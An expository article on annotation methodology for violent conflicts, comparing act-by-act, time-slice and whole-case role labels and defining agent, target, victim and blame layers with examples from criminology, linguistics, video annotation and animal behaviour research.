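# Labelling roles act by act in escalating conflicts

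## Why one label per person can misdescribe a fight

Annotation means attaching labels from a fixed list to recorded material so that people can count and compare what it contains. Annotators attach the labels by following a codebook, which is a set of written definitions and rules. Conflict researchers use annotation to record who did what to whom. Criminologists annotate surveillance footage of street fights, political scientists annotate reports of armed clashes, and computer scientists annotate abusive messages on social media.

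The simplest way to annotate a conflict is to label each person as either a perpetrator, a victim or a bystander for the whole of it. These whole-case labels work well when one person does all the harm, but less well when people trade blows, because the person who takes one punch may throw the next.

The alternative is to label the conflict act by act. An act is one thing that one party does toward another, at a particular time in the recording or place in the text. The party who performs the act is its agent, and the party the agent directs it toward is its target. Neither word implies blame. When a police officer handcuffs a robber, the officer is the agent and the robber is the target. A "victim" is a party whom someone has wrongfully harmed. An annotator can usually identify the target of a punch from a clear view of it, but calling that person a victim also requires a judgement, for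 instance that the punch was not self-defence.

### Homicide as a sequence of moves

Sociologists were describing violence as an exchange of moves long before anyone annotated video of it. The American sociologist David Luckenbill published an influential account in 1977. It covered seventy killings in California, which Luckenbill reconstructed from case files that included witness interviews and court testimony. In all seventy, Luckenbill argued, the death came at the end of a "character contest", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a confrontation in which each opponent tries to save face at the other's expense by refusing to back down. Weenink, Tuma and van Bruchem (2022), in *How to Start a Fight*, set out the sequence in six steps, which run roughly as follows:

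1. The eventual victim makes an opening move.
2. The eventual offender takes the move as a personal affront.
3. The offender retaliates, typically with a verbal or physical challenge.
4. The victim responds in a way that creates a "working agreement" to settle the matter by violence. Neither party leaves or apologises.
5. The two fight, and the victim falls, dead or dying.
6. The offender flees, waits for the police, or stays because onlookers prevent an escape.

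The opening move was often slight. *The Influence of Audience Presence on Cases of Victim Precipitated Homicide* (Hunt, 2014) reports that the offender took offence at something the victim did in slightly over 40 percent of the cases, and at something the victim failed to do in more than 30 percent. In the remaining quarter, the offender took offence at a gesture, usually a flirtation. In over half of the cases, the offender learned what the move meant from the victim or onlookers. A refusal or a glance became the first move only because the offender read it as one, and some of the people who "opened" these contests may not have known they were in one. A codebook for such cases needs rules on whether an omission counts as an act and whose interpretation the annotator should follow.

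Hunt explains that Luckenbill used "victim" and "offender" simply to mark who died and who struck the final blow. These labels are based on how the event ended, but the analyst also applies them to its beginning, when nobody had yet hit anyone. Luckenbill was aware of this. In *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists*, Ejbye-Ernst, Lindegaard and Bernasco (2021) report his argument that categories such as victim and perpetrator are "heuristic labels", convenient names that may switch from one person to another during the conflict.

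Other criminologists had reached much the same view. *Victim-Precipitated Criminal Homicide*, by the psychiatrist Dietz, reviews the early literature, including a 1955 article in which Henri Ellenberger observed that the order of provocations in a scuffle is often impossible to reconstruct, and that one "unfortunate blow" makes one fighter a murderer and the other a victim. Marvin Wolfgang classed 150 of 588 criminal homicides in Philadelphia between 1948 and 1952 (26 percent) as "victim-precipitated", meaning that the person who died had been the first to use a deadly weapon or strike a blow. Voss and Hepburn later found a share of 37.9 percent in Chicago, or 118 of 311 cases. Lynn Curtis, who studied 17 American cities, thought that in relatively trivial quarrels between poor Black males the difference between victim and offender was often blurred and "mostly a function of who got whom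 first".

This evidence is limited because it all comes from killings. One of the two main witnesses is dead, the other has a strong motive to say that the dead person started it, and the files contain no fights that everyone survived. Curtis lacked the information to classify many of the cases, and leaving those out raised the victim-precipitated share of the homicides that police had cleared by arrest from 22 to 39 percent. The historical figures show that a substantial minority of recorded victims had also used violence minutes earlier, but they are too rough to support anything more exact.

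Scholars also disagree with Luckenbill about the mechanism, and Weenink and colleagues describe two rival accounts. Lonnie Athens rejects the "working agreement" because he thinks each party is trying to dominate the other, which leaves them nothing to agree on. Randall Collins observes that tension and fear make violence hard for most people to commit. One way past that barrier is to feel dominant, for example when the opponent looks weak or goes passive. Dominance therefore comes before the violence in Collins's model, whereas in Luckenbill's and Athens's models the violence stops once somebody has achieved it. This disagreement affects labelling. If violence is a contest that lasts until one side dominates, both parties are likely to be agents for most of its length. If it tends to begin once one side is dominant, that side will do much of the physical harm, and a single label for each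 person will lose less information.

### An invented fight

The table below shows an invented fight between three people, A, B and C, that lasts about half a minute. Severity runs from 1 (mildest) to 4 (most severe).

| No. | Time | Agent | Act | Target | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:00 | A | insults | B | 1 |
| 2 | 0:10 | B | shoves | A | 2 |
| 3 | 0:14 | A | punches | B | 3 |
| 4 | 0:20 | C | pulls away (intervention) | A | no score |
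| 5 | 0:25 | B | punches, while C holds A | A | 3 |
| 6 | 0:28 | B | kicks, with A on the ground | A | 4 |
| 7 | 0:31 | C | punches | B | 3 |

Five of the seven acts are harmful ones between A and B. A is the agent of two (the insult and the first punch), and B is the agent of three (the shove, the second punch and the kick). If an annotator must name one perpetrator, choosing A fits only two of the five acts. Choosing B fits three, but is wrong for the insult and for the punch that B took in the face. A single perpetrator label also can't record that the direction of harm between the two changes three times in the first 25 seconds.

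A third choice is to label each person both a perpetrator and a victim. US police crime reporting has a code for such incidents, meant for bar brawls and for couples whom the police charge with assaulting each other. The double label is consistent with the table, but it does not distinguish an insult from a kick to a person on the ground, and it omits the order of events.

C poses a different problem. At 0:20 C is a third party, someone who intervenes in a conflict between others, and "peacemaker" would be a fair description. Eleven seconds later C punches B. A single label for the whole case has to ignore one of these acts. Two acts also overlap, because B's second punch lands while C is holding A. B is the agent of that punch and A is its target, but C's attempt to stop the fight leaves A unable to block it. An annotator with a table of acts can at least see the overlap.

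The whole-case label also depends on where the recording starts and stops. A viewer whose clip ends at 0:15 sees A commit two harmful acts and B one, while a viewer whose clip starts at 0:24 sees B punch and then kick a person who never hits back. Both could label carefully and still name different people as the perpetrator.

A person's label can also depend on the definition used. Suppose that A dies from the kick. In Luckenbill's usage, A is then the victim and B the offender throughout the fight. Whether A "precipitated" the death depends on what counts as provocation. B's shove was the first use of force, so if a shove counts as a blow, A did not precipitate the death. If only a punch counts, A struck first and the killing was victim-precipitated. Hunt, who coded homicides in Dallas, also counted verbal provocation, and under that rule A precipitated the death with the insult at 0:00.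 The rows of the table are the same under all three rules.

### When one label is enough

Plenty of violence is unlike this example. Weenink and colleagues analysed three filmed street fights in detail. Two were mutual contests. In the third, one aggressive person worked to turn an unwilling opponent's behaviour into grounds for an attack, and the opponent did not respond in kind. One label per person describes that third fight accurately, and a table of its acts would list the same agent and target in almost every row. Weenink and colleagues chose the three fights for contrast, so their sample doesn't show how common each type is.

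The researchers selected cases in which one party at some point used violence on someone who no longer posed a threat, so even the two mutual contests contained such a stretch. The invented fight has one too, from 0:25 to 0:28. Many people would say that A is plainly the victim there, whatever A did earlier. Act labels let an annotator call A a victim at 0:28 without having to call A a victim at 0:14.

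Changing roles during a conflict is not rare, at least among people who intervene. Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues cite earlier research by Felson and colleagues in which, in 48 percent of the cases with active third parties, the third party had begun as one of the main antagonists. In their study of surveillance footage from Amsterdam, they therefore classified each behaviour rather than each individual, so the same person could be a third party in one act and an antagonist in another. They suspect that earlier researchers gave each third party one fixed type partly for convenience, because nobody can write down a fast, chaotic fight in real time. Their results also partly support the older practice, since when the same person intervened twice in a row, the second intervention was mostly at the same level of aggression as the first.

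Recording that a victim insulted, shoved or hit somebody can also look like blaming the victim. Research on victim precipitation came to be seen that way in the 1960s and 1970s, when Menachem Amir's work on rape counted a woman's "bad" reputation toward precipitation. In *More than Just Reacting*, Fuller, Porter and Leclerc (2025) mapped the sequence of moves in 149 cases of domestic violence, sexual assault and physical assault in Australia, and found that victims and offenders each influenced what the other did next. They treat victims who argue or fight back as agents, but hold the offender wholly responsible because the offender chose to commit the crime. Their data cannot test whether the fixed labels were right, since the accounts come from psychological evaluations of people who had applied for compensation as victims. The study does show that a researcher can record individual acts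 while keeping a firm judgement of the whole case.

The sociologist Paul Rock's *Murderers, victims and 'survivors'. The social construction of deviance* (1998) contrasts two views of homicide. Criminologists conventionally see a murder as the end of a long and bitter exchange in which the moral identities of the parties blur. Organisations of bereaved relatives see it as a chaotic episode that leaves a stark opposition of victim and offender. Separating "target" from "victim" removes part of this conflict, because a table of acts doesn't record who deserved what. But somebody still has to decide whether the record begins with the insult or the kick, and a family could reasonably object to that choice.

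Labelling act by act also takes more work. The table of the invented fight has 34 filled entries for times, agents, acts, targets and severities, where a whole-case scheme would need three labels. Filling it in also requires a recording in which all seven acts are visible. Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues collected footage of 165 situations and could use only 62 for act-by-act coding, even before applying a further criterion specific to their research question. Some clips contained no conflict, some were too blurred, and 72 were missing substantial parts of the conflict. A coder who needed only to name the main aggressor could probably have used more of the clips, but would have been less sure that the missing minutes didn't change the answer.

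Act-by-act labels can preserve changes of role that a whole-case label has to discard, but they take more time and require better material. They preserve more when roles reverse often, and the usefulness of that detail depends on whether anyone can get from a list of acts to a verdict, a judgement of responsibility for the whole case. Any project that annotates conflict has to decide when the extra detail justifies the extra work.

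## Choosing what gets a label: the act, the time slice or the case

An annotator can attach role labels to four kinds of unit. A timed act is a single act, such as an insult or a punch, with its place in the recording. A time slice is a fixed stretch, such as five seconds, that receives one set of labels whatever happens in it. A mention is a word or sentence in a text that refers to an act. The largest unit is the whole case. The choice of unit limits which role reversals an analyst can find later. A role reversal occurs when the target of one harmful act between two people becomes the agent of the next harmful act between them.

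### The record for a timed act

The basic record has four fields: (agent, target, start, end). B's kick in the invented fight might be recorded as (B, A, 0:28, 0:29). *Modelling Interaction Duration in Relational Event Models* (Lakdawala, Leenders and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fields, named sender, receiver, start time and end time. A codebook usually adds the type of act and its severity.

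Each record has its own start and end, so acts can overlap. If C holds A from 0:20 to 0:27, B's punch at 0:25 falls inside that hold. Allen's interval algebra distinguishes 13 ways in which two stretches of time can relate, including "before", "overlaps" and "during". *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) applies the algebra to stories. Video annotators don't have to choose a relation, because the start and end times determine it.

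A punch lasts almost no time. When Lakdawala and colleagues modelled a street fight, they gave seven such acts zero duration. Bruggeman (2025), in *The distribution of violent event and interevent times in enduring conflicts*, counted each individual punch or kick as one second long because the videos often did not allow exact timing. Both conventions usually preserve the order of blows, but neither can show how long each person spent hitting the other.

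Some acts have several targets, as when A threatens B and C in one sentence. Researchers often split such an act into separate pairs, one for each target. *Point process modeling for directed interaction networks* (2010) shows that splitting e-mails with several recipients this way introduces a bias that analysts can calculate and sometimes correct. In a simple count of acts, one threat to three people would become three threats. It is safer to record the targets as a set, (A, {B, C}, start, end), and to split the set only when studying a particular pair.

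Standing threats and omissions are harder to time. A person who holds a knife throughout a quarrel may have drawn it before the recording began. *NarrativeTime* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for ordering the events in a text, has a category for events whose start or end is unknown. The annotator ties such an event to a moment when it was certainly going on and leaves the unknown start or end open. A codebook for fights can use the same rule, which is better than having annotators invent a start time for the threat.

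Rogers and colleagues also put things that did not happen on the timeline and mark them with a minus sign. Their example is a man who didn't send his mother a birthday present. A codebook for fights could include an omission only if somebody visibly reacts to it, for instance when A demands an apology, B stays silent and A then shoves B. An analyst can later remove all the marked omissions and check whether the results change.

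### What time slices lose

With fixed time slices, annotators don't have to find exactly where each event starts and ends. Sadhu, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used slices in *Visual Semantic Role Labeling for Video Understanding* to label about 29,000 ten-second film clips. For each two-second slice, a worker chose a verb for the most salient event and then named the parties to it. In an early version, workers marked the start and end of each event, and events could overlap. This took about three times as long and produced very noisy labels. The researchers chose two seconds after examining about 50 videos. Events in those videos typically lasted more than one second, and slices longer than two seconds often contained several events worth keeping.

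The drawback appears when two people hit each other within one slice. In the invented fight, the five harmful acts between A and B make four transitions, three of which are reversals. Suppose each slice takes the direction of the most severe act between A and B.

With 15-second slices, the first slice contains the insult, the shove and A's punch. The punch is the most severe act, so the direction is from A to B. The second slice contains B's punch and kick, so the direction is from B to A, and only one reversal is left.

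Five-second slices do no better. The insult has its own slice, labelled as going from A to B. B's shove at 0:10 and A's punch at 0:14 share the next slice in which A and B interact. The punch outranks the shove, so that slice is also labelled A to B. B's punch and kick then share a slice labelled B to A. The labels therefore omit the shove and the two reversals of direction around it.

| Unit | Units to label in the invented fight | Reversals found between A and B |
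|---|---|---|
| Timed act | 7 acts | 3 |
| 2-second slice | 16 slices | 3 |
| 5-second slice | 7 slices | 1 |
| 15-second slice | 3 slices | 1 |
| Whole case | 3 people | 0 |

Five-second slices therefore require as many units as timed acts do here, but capture only a third of the reversals. This is partly because of where the slices start. If they started one second later, a boundary would fall at 0:11, between the shove and the punch, and the labels would show all three reversals. Four fifths of the possible starting points give the same result. To capture every reversal wherever the boundaries fall, a slice must be no longer than the shortest gap between two opposing acts, which is four seconds in this fight. Real fights can be faster. The one that Lakdawala and colleagues modelled had 220 acts in nine minutes, so an average five-second slice would contain about two.

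This requirement differs from the usual advice for time sampling. ABA International's *Suggestions for Teaching Time Sampling* (2024) recommends intervals no longer than the behaviour itself, but that advice is for estimating how long a behaviour lasts. To find out who answered whom, a researcher has to look at the gaps between acts instead.

Annotators could also give a slice both directions, which would mark 0:10 to 0:15 as mutual. This would keep the shove but lose the fact that it came first. Looking at single instants is even riskier. An annotator who checked the invented fight at 0:00, 0:05, 0:10 and so on would see the insult, the shove and B's punch, but would miss A's punch and B's kick, so the record would not show A hitting anyone.

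### Where the record starts and stops

A record that starts late leaves out the provocation and some reversals. In the invented fight, a record that starts at 0:05 omits the insult and keeps two of the three reversals. A record that starts at 0:12 also omits the shove and keeps only one reversal.

American courts have disagreed about a similar choice. In *Barnes v. Felix*, a case about a police shooting, the lower courts considered only the two seconds when the officer stood on the doorsill of a moving car, according to the law firm Dorsey's *Supreme Court Update*. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in May 2025. It held that the inquiry into whether the force was reasonable "has no time limit", because earlier events may show why an officer would see an ambiguous movement as threatening or innocuous. It also said that the situation at the moment of the shooting will often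 matter most.

A court can follow that principle because it examines one case at a time. Annotators who code hundreds of cases need a rule they will all apply the same way. One workable rule is to start at the first hostile act the material shows, whoever commits it, and to flag every recording that begins mid-conflict. The analyst can then check whether the flagged cases give different results. Any rule of this kind misses events outside the record, such as an insult from the previous week, so the first recorded act should not automatically count as the cause of the fight.

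It is hard to decide when a fight has ended, because fights pause. In 59 videos of street fights, Bruggeman found gaps of up to 95 seconds between violent events. A rule that ended a fight's record after a minute of calm would have split at least one of those fights in two. Bruggeman also suspects that the videos underrepresent long gaps, since bystanders have little reason to keep filming when nothing is happening. Studies of warfare typically use a whole day as their smallest unit, so pauses this short don't appear in their data.

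### Accounts told out of order

Video normally shows acts in the order they happened, but a written account may begin with the worst moment. Suppose a newspaper reports the invented fight like this: "B knocked A down with a punch and then kicked A. Seconds earlier, B had shoved A. According to a witness, A started the fight with an insult and answered the shove with a punch."

The report has six mentions of harmful acts but describes only five acts, because it mentions the shove twice. An annotator who listed the acts in order of first mention would have three by B followed by two by A. That list has one role reversal and suggests that A retaliated only at the end. In time order, there are three reversals and A acts first. Annotators therefore have to merge mentions of the same act and put the acts in time order before they compare roles.

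In the 360 English stories of Sakhawat and colleagues, 23.9 percent of the pairs of events with a clear before-and-after order appeared in reverse. The researchers wrote the stories themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often witnesses or reporters tell events out of order. The amount of reordering also varied widely between stories, and 90 were completely linear.

The standard tool for recording the order of events is TimeML, a markup language in which annotators link pairs of events with relations such as "before", "includes" and "simultaneous". There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n events, so five acts make 10 pairs and 17 acts make 136. In TimeBank, the best-known collection of news texts with TimeML labels, annotators linked only 1 to 5 percent of the possible pairs, which can leave an analyst unable to tell which of two blows came first.

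Two newer tools reduce the work. With *EventFull*, by Eirew, Nachshoni and colleagues (2024), the annotator links some pairs of events and the software fills in the links that follow logically. If the shove came before the punch and the punch before the kick, then the shove came before the kick. The annotator then looks for repeated mentions only among events that happened at the same time. With *NarrativeTime*, the annotator gives each event a number on a timeline instead of linking pairs, and can insert a forgotten event between 1 and 2 by numbering it 1.5. Placing five events told out of order takes 5 actions on a timeline and 20 with pairs, by the count in an earlier version of *NarrativeTime* (Rogers, Smelkov and Rumshisky, 2019).

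Sometimes the text doesn't give the order. "They punched each other" names two agents but not who struck first, so the codebook should let annotators mark the order as unknown. Careful readers also disagree. When Rogers and colleagues (2024) examined the disagreements between two expert annotators in six news texts, they attributed only 8 percent to mistakes. In 30 percent, the annotators differed on whether a group of events happened one after another or at roughly the same time, which in a fight separates an exchange of blows from a simultaneous clash.

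Language models can do part of the ordering, though the cheaper ones are still less reliable on flashbacks. Sakhawat and colleagues tested five models for about nine dollars in total. When the best model gave an answer about which of two events came first, it was right over 90 percent of the time, but only 74 percent of the time when both the story and the prompt's list of events put the later event first. Edited video can contain flashbacks too, and in *NEST* (2026) five of seven video models identified no flashback relations correctly. The models it names date from 2025, and stronger ones have since come out.

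### How long each unit takes

In *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection*, Yoshida, Shibata and colleagues (2024) timed eight workers as they labelled three video collections in several ways. The ranges below cover the three collections.

| What the workers labelled | Minutes of work per minute of video |
|---|---|
| Start and end of every action | 1.92 to 4.49 |
| One moment within every action | 1.10 to 3.03 |
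| One frame every 5 seconds | 0.95 to 1.60 |
| One frame every 30 seconds | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Kinds of action in the whole video | 0.45 to 1.11 |

Marking the start and end of each action took between three and five times as long as labelling the whole video. It took about twice as long in the two collections with the most densely packed actions as in the third, while the time needed to check a frame every few seconds varied less. Coding a fast fight act by act therefore takes a lot of time.

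These workers named only the kind of action. Sadhu and colleagues' workers also recorded who did it to whom and how the events were connected, and needed about five minutes for a ten-second clip, or 30 minutes per minute of video. For texts, Rogers and colleagues (2024) report that experienced annotators took 20 to 30 minutes to put the events in an average news article in time order.

The annotation software may affect labelling time as much as the choice of unit does. *A Generalized & Robust Framework For Timestamp Supervision in Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022) reports that marking the start of every action in a one-minute video took 54 seconds, compared with 300 seconds for full labels in an earlier study. Different annotators' start times for the same action had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. An error of that size would seldom reverse the order of the shove and the punch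 in the invented fight, which are four seconds apart, but it could easily reverse two blows thrown within the same second. None of these studies timed the coding of fights, so a project should time its own pilot before setting a budget.

### A rule for choosing

An analyst can turn timed acts into labels for time slices or whole cases, but can't recover the acts from those coarser labels. *A Relational Event Approach to Modeling Behavioral Dynamics* (2017) similarly advises statisticians to keep events as a sequence where possible instead of adding them up within time windows.

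A project can start by coding a small sample of perhaps 20 cases as timed acts, then calculating slice labels and whole-case labels from those records. If both kinds of coarser label lead to the same answer to the research question as the timed acts, the project can use either for the remaining cases. If only the whole-case labels lead to a different answer, it can use slices, provided that they are no longer than the shortest gap between opposing acts in the sample. When that gap is only a second or two, slices save little work and timed acts are the better choice. With written sources, the mention is the right unit for studying how a text portrays the parties. To study what the parties did, annotators should merge the mentions into acts and put the acts in time order before labelling them.

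## Defining the roles

Once a project has chosen its unit, its codebook has to define the labels. Everyday words for conflict tend to answer several questions at once. "Attacker" identifies who acted, but it also suggests that somebody got hurt and that the attacker was to blame. A codebook can ask for these things separately:

1. Direction: who did what to whom? The answer names an agent and a target.
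2. Harm: who, if anyone, got hurt?
3. Blame: who, if anyone, acted wrongly?

Each question produces its own layer of labels, and the same role can be assigned to different people in different layers. Suppose D swings a bottle at E and misses. E shoves D away, and D falls and breaks a wrist.

| Act | Agent | Target | Harmed | In the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D swings a bottle at E | D | E | nobody | D |
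| E shoves D | E | D | D | nobody |

E is the agent of the only act that hurt anyone, but most people would say D was the wrongdoer. An annotator who has only the labels "perpetrator" and "victim" must either call E the perpetrator of the shove or falsely record that D shoved E. With three layers, the annotator can record that E hurt D and leave open whether E was right to do so.

The target and the harmed person can also differ. If D throws a bottle at E but hits a passer-by, E is the target and the passer-by is the harmed person.

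### How linguists label agents and targets

Linguists have labelled who does what to whom in large collections of text, mostly without addressing blame. In one such collection, PropBank, annotators first choose the sense of each verb and then number the participants according to a list for that sense. According to *English PropBank Annotation Guidelines* (Bonial, Bonn and colleagues, 2015), ARG0 is usually the agent or cause and ARG1 the person or thing that the action affects. The window is ARG1 both in "John broke the window" and in "The window broke". Higher numbers change their meaning from verb to verb, and even between senses of one verb. When Mary leaves a room, ARG2 is her destination, but when she leaves someone her pearls, ARG2 is the person who gets them. A conflict researcher can therefore compare ARG0 and ARG1 across verbs such as "shove" and "kick", but generally not the higher-numbered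 roles.

Labelling something ARG0 does not imply blame. In two of the examples in PropBank's *attack* entry, ARG0 is the rust in an attack of rust on a hinge and the nerves in an attack of nerves at a piano recital.

PropBank is less suited to conflicts in which both sides act. A participant who is both agent and patient (the affected party) gets only the ARG0 label. In "John and Mary met at a cocktail party", both people are ARG0 and nobody is ARG1. For a noun like "altercation", PropBank's entry lists only a "first participant" and a "second participant". In the entry's example, a man makes a claim about "his altercation with Yeezy", so the man is the first participant. If Yeezy had complained about the same altercation, the labels would presumably have been reversed.

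FrameNet uses named roles instead of numbers. Its basic unit is the frame, a description of a type of situation and the participants in it. The frame for cooking, for example, has a Cook, Food and a Container. In PreMOn, an online database that reproduces FrameNet's definitions, the *Attack* entry has an Assailant who physically attacks a Victim. The *Counterattack* entry uses the same two names, but there the Victim, or somebody on the Victim's side, attacked first. In "A attacked B, and B counterattacked", B is the Victim of the first act and A is the Victim of the second. "Victim" in these frames means only "target", so the label can apply to both sides of a feud and does not imply that either is innocent.

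Words such as "fight" and "clash" belong to a different frame, *Hostile_encounter*. PreMOn's entry for it has two opposing sides, Side_1 and Side_2, and doesn't distinguish attacker from victim. A codebook needs a label like this for sentences that report a fight without specifying who hit whom, because otherwise annotators will have to guess.

Of the codebooks, the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005), which covers events in news reports, comes closest to separating direction from harm. An attack has an attacker and a target, while an injury or death is a separate event with an agent and a victim. If a bomb in a café kills three people, the café is the target of the attack and the three people are the victims of the death event. The US standards institute NIST uses the same pairs of roles in *Event Argument Extraction*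 (2014), its rules for a later evaluation of software that extracts events from text.

A "victim" in ACE is anyone who suffers physical harm or dies, including by accident. In one of the consortium's examples, two Palestinian attackers died and two Israeli soldiers were wounded in an ambush on an Israeli jeep. The attackers are the agents of the soldiers' injuries and, by the consortium's definitions, the victims in their own deaths. Annotators can record both roles from a single sentence.

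Two of ACE's rules may cause problems in a conflict codebook. ACE counts unintended targets as targets, so a passer-by hit by D's bottle would be one, and the label would no longer show whom D was aiming at. Annotators also name an agent even when that person's involvement is uncertain. In "Einhorn was accused of killing Maddux", they label Einhorn the agent of the death. A conflict codebook that follows this rule needs another field to record that the role is alleged and by whom.

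### Agents by degree

All these schemes put each participant in one category per act. In 1991 the linguist David Dowty argued that this cannot work neatly, because a short list of roles has blurred boundaries and a list long enough to have clear ones is too fragmented for general conclusions. The same problem arises in a conflict codebook if "aggressor" has to be supplemented with "provoked aggressor" and "reluctant aggressor".

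Dowty instead proposed two clusters of properties, which he called proto-roles. The proto-agent properties include taking part by choice, being able to perceive, and causing a change in someone or something else. The proto-patient properties include undergoing a change and being affected by another participant. A participant is more agent-like the more proto-agent properties it has, and more patient-like the more proto-patient properties it has. It can have some of each. For example, two wrestlers who choose to fight and both get hurt are each partly agent and partly patient.

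Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues (2015), in *Semantic Proto-Roles*, turned such properties into questions that people without linguistic training can answer. For example, how likely is it that a participant chose to be involved? The answers run from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and 3 means that there is not enough information. Three of their sentences contain the verb "kill", and PropBank's label for the killer is the same in all three. The ratings are not:

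| Who kills | Caused it | Chose to be involved | Aware of being involved | Sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An untrained woman, whose client dies in a "botched job" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| An antibody, which kills a cell | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An assassin, who kills a judge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The affected party can have agent-like properties too. Someone who sees a punch coming, for example, is aware of it without having chosen it. Participants classed as patients in another scheme, VerbNet, averaged 4.5 for awareness and only 3.2 for choice, although those averages leave out the many patients for which the questions made no sense.

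Across the whole collection, the answers formed about 800 combinations, most of them rare. This supports Dowty's view that participants don't fall into a few clean types. But the sentences came from PropBank, and many described business events, so they can't show how much roles vary in fights.

One annotator spent close to 350 hours rating just over 9,000 participants, or a little over two minutes each. At that rate, rating both parties to all seven acts of the invented fight would take about half an hour. Agreement between this annotator and four other people was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

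A conflict project could keep two or three of the questions, such as those on choice, awareness and change of state, and add others later. According to *The Universal Decompositional Semantics Dataset and Decomp Toolkit* (2019), new properties can be added without relabelling the old material. But none of Reisinger and colleagues' questions is about blame, so an assassin and a person fighting off an assassin could both score 5 for choice.

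### Roles with a moral judgement built in

Some schemes do build blame into the role itself. *Identifying Morality Frames in Political Tweets using Relational Learning* (Roy, Pacheco and Goldwasser, 2021) starts from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into at least five kinds, including care, fairness and loyalty. The paper gives each kind its own set of roles, called a morality frame. The frame for care and harm has three roles: the entity causing harm, the entity providing care, and the target of the care or harm.

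The researchers applied the frames to 1,599 tweets by US politicians. Paid online workers saw each tweet with its moral foundation and marked the words that answered questions such as "Which entity is causing the harm?" At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers kept a role if two of them chose it for the same words. Average agreement for the five foundations ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 on a measure similar to kappa. The measure is strict because if one worker marked "Trump" and another marked "President Trump", they counted as partly disagreeing.

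The same entity often had opposite roles. One conservative tweet portrays the mandates of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, as harming small businesses. A liberal one portrays the Act as caring for people with pre-existing conditions and Republicans as causing the harm. The labels therefore show portrayed roles, which are the roles a text gives the parties. Labels like protagonist, antagonist and innocent do the same for people in the news. In the invented fight, one onlooker might write that C protected B from A, and another that C pinned A down so that B could land a punch.

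Morality frames have two drawbacks for labelling escalating conflicts. The question used to identify targets was "Which entity needs care, or is being harmed?", so a person with a broken nose and a person who only needs protection get the same label. Roy and colleagues also built their software for predicting roles on the assumption that politicians of one party will consistently treat an entity as either good or bad on a given topic. That assumption is reasonable for polarised politics, but in a fight it would bias the labels towards one role per person.

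### Aggressors and victims among vervet monkeys

Biologists who study animal conflict can't ask the animals what they intended, so they define roles by behaviour. For *Correlates of social role and conflict severity in wild vervet monkey agonistic screams* (2019), Mercier, Déaux and colleagues recorded the screams of 26 wild monkeys in South Africa during conflicts. They classed a monkey as an aggressor if it showed at least one behaviour from a list that included staring, displacing, chasing, hitting, grabbing and biting. They classed it as a victim if it showed at least one from another list, which included avoiding, fleeing, looking for support and redirecting the aggression onto another animal.

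The researchers allowed roles to change within one conflict. A monkey running from an aggressor may turn on a third monkey, or may recruit helpers and chase the aggressor away. The researchers started a new "bout" each time a role or the severity changed. This is a compromise between labelling every act and labelling the whole case, because each monkey keeps its role only until the behaviour changes.

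Two observers agreed closely on the roles (kappa = 0.90). Victims' screams were also longer and higher-pitched than aggressors' screams, a difference that was not part of the role definitions. The final sample of 119 bouts from 95 conflicts doesn't show how often roles changed, because the researchers chose screams from different conflicts where they could and discarded more than half of the recordings for poor quality.

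The lists would still need work before anyone used them on people. Two monkeys that only bite each other are both aggressors, and neither is a victim. A monkey that redirects its aggression fits both lists, as the victim of one animal and the aggressor toward another. A record that names an agent and a target removes that ambiguity by tying each role to a specific pair.

### Defence, retaliation and intervention

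So far, a record of E's shove would look like a record of any other shove. A codebook could label it "defence", and could also label B's shove in the invented fight "retaliation" and C's attempt to pull A away "intervention". These labels would make the record more useful, because someone who only counts harmful acts will find one by E and none by D. The annotator watched D swing the bottle and is well placed to add that context. If the annotator leaves it out, the analyst has to go back to the video.

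But the labels require a judgement about motive, which a video doesn't show directly. FrameNet's definitions differ in how much they require. A counterattack only has to respond to an earlier attack. In PreMOn's *Revenge* entry, an Avenger punishes an Offender for an earlier injury and must think the earlier act was wrong, regardless of the law. The Avenger doesn't have to be the injured person.

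Written accounts sometimes include the motive for an act, which people in a street fight seldom announce. The example in PropBank's entry for *avenge* is a news report that Islamic Jihad took responsibility for killing a Saudi embassy employee to avenge 16 beheadings. The entry defines what the avenger responds to as "a perceived wrong", so an annotator can record the group's reason without endorsing it.

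"Retaliation" also depends on where the record starts. PropBank's entry for *retaliate* includes a role for the "instigating entity or act", so anyone who uses the word has in effect decided who instigated the exchange. B's shove looks unprovoked in a record that starts after the insult. In a long feud, both sides can call nearly everything they do retaliation, so the label no longer distinguishes between them.

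Another problem with "defence" is that it sounds like an excuse. Annotators who sympathise with one fighter may label more of that fighter's acts as defence, which mixes judgements from the blame layer into a label meant to describe what happened. Whether a court would accept the act as self-defence is a separate question.

Mercier and colleagues defined "support" without reference to motive. A monkey gives support if it enters an ongoing conflict and behaves aggressively toward one of the two opponents. Observers can check this easily, but the rule doesn't work well for peacemakers. When C grabs A at 0:20, C would count as supporting B, because grabbing is on the list of aggressive behaviours.

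A workable compromise is to split each label into a part that annotators can see and a part that they have to infer:

| Label | What an annotator can see | What an annotator has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | The target was attacking somebody when the act began | The agent wanted to stop the attack |
| Retaliation | The target had earlier acted against the agent or the agent's side | The agent wanted to pay the target back |
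| Intervention | The agent stepped into a conflict between others | The agent wanted to end the conflict, or to help one side |

Annotators would always fill in the visible part. For motive, they could use Reisinger and colleagues' five-point scale, which lets them answer that they don't have enough information. When a text includes an explicit reason, they could record it separately, as PropBank's annotators do. Bonial and colleagues have one tag for purposes and another for causes, and tell annotators to use the cause tag when they can't decide between the two. The analyst can then check whether leaving out the inferred motives changes the results.

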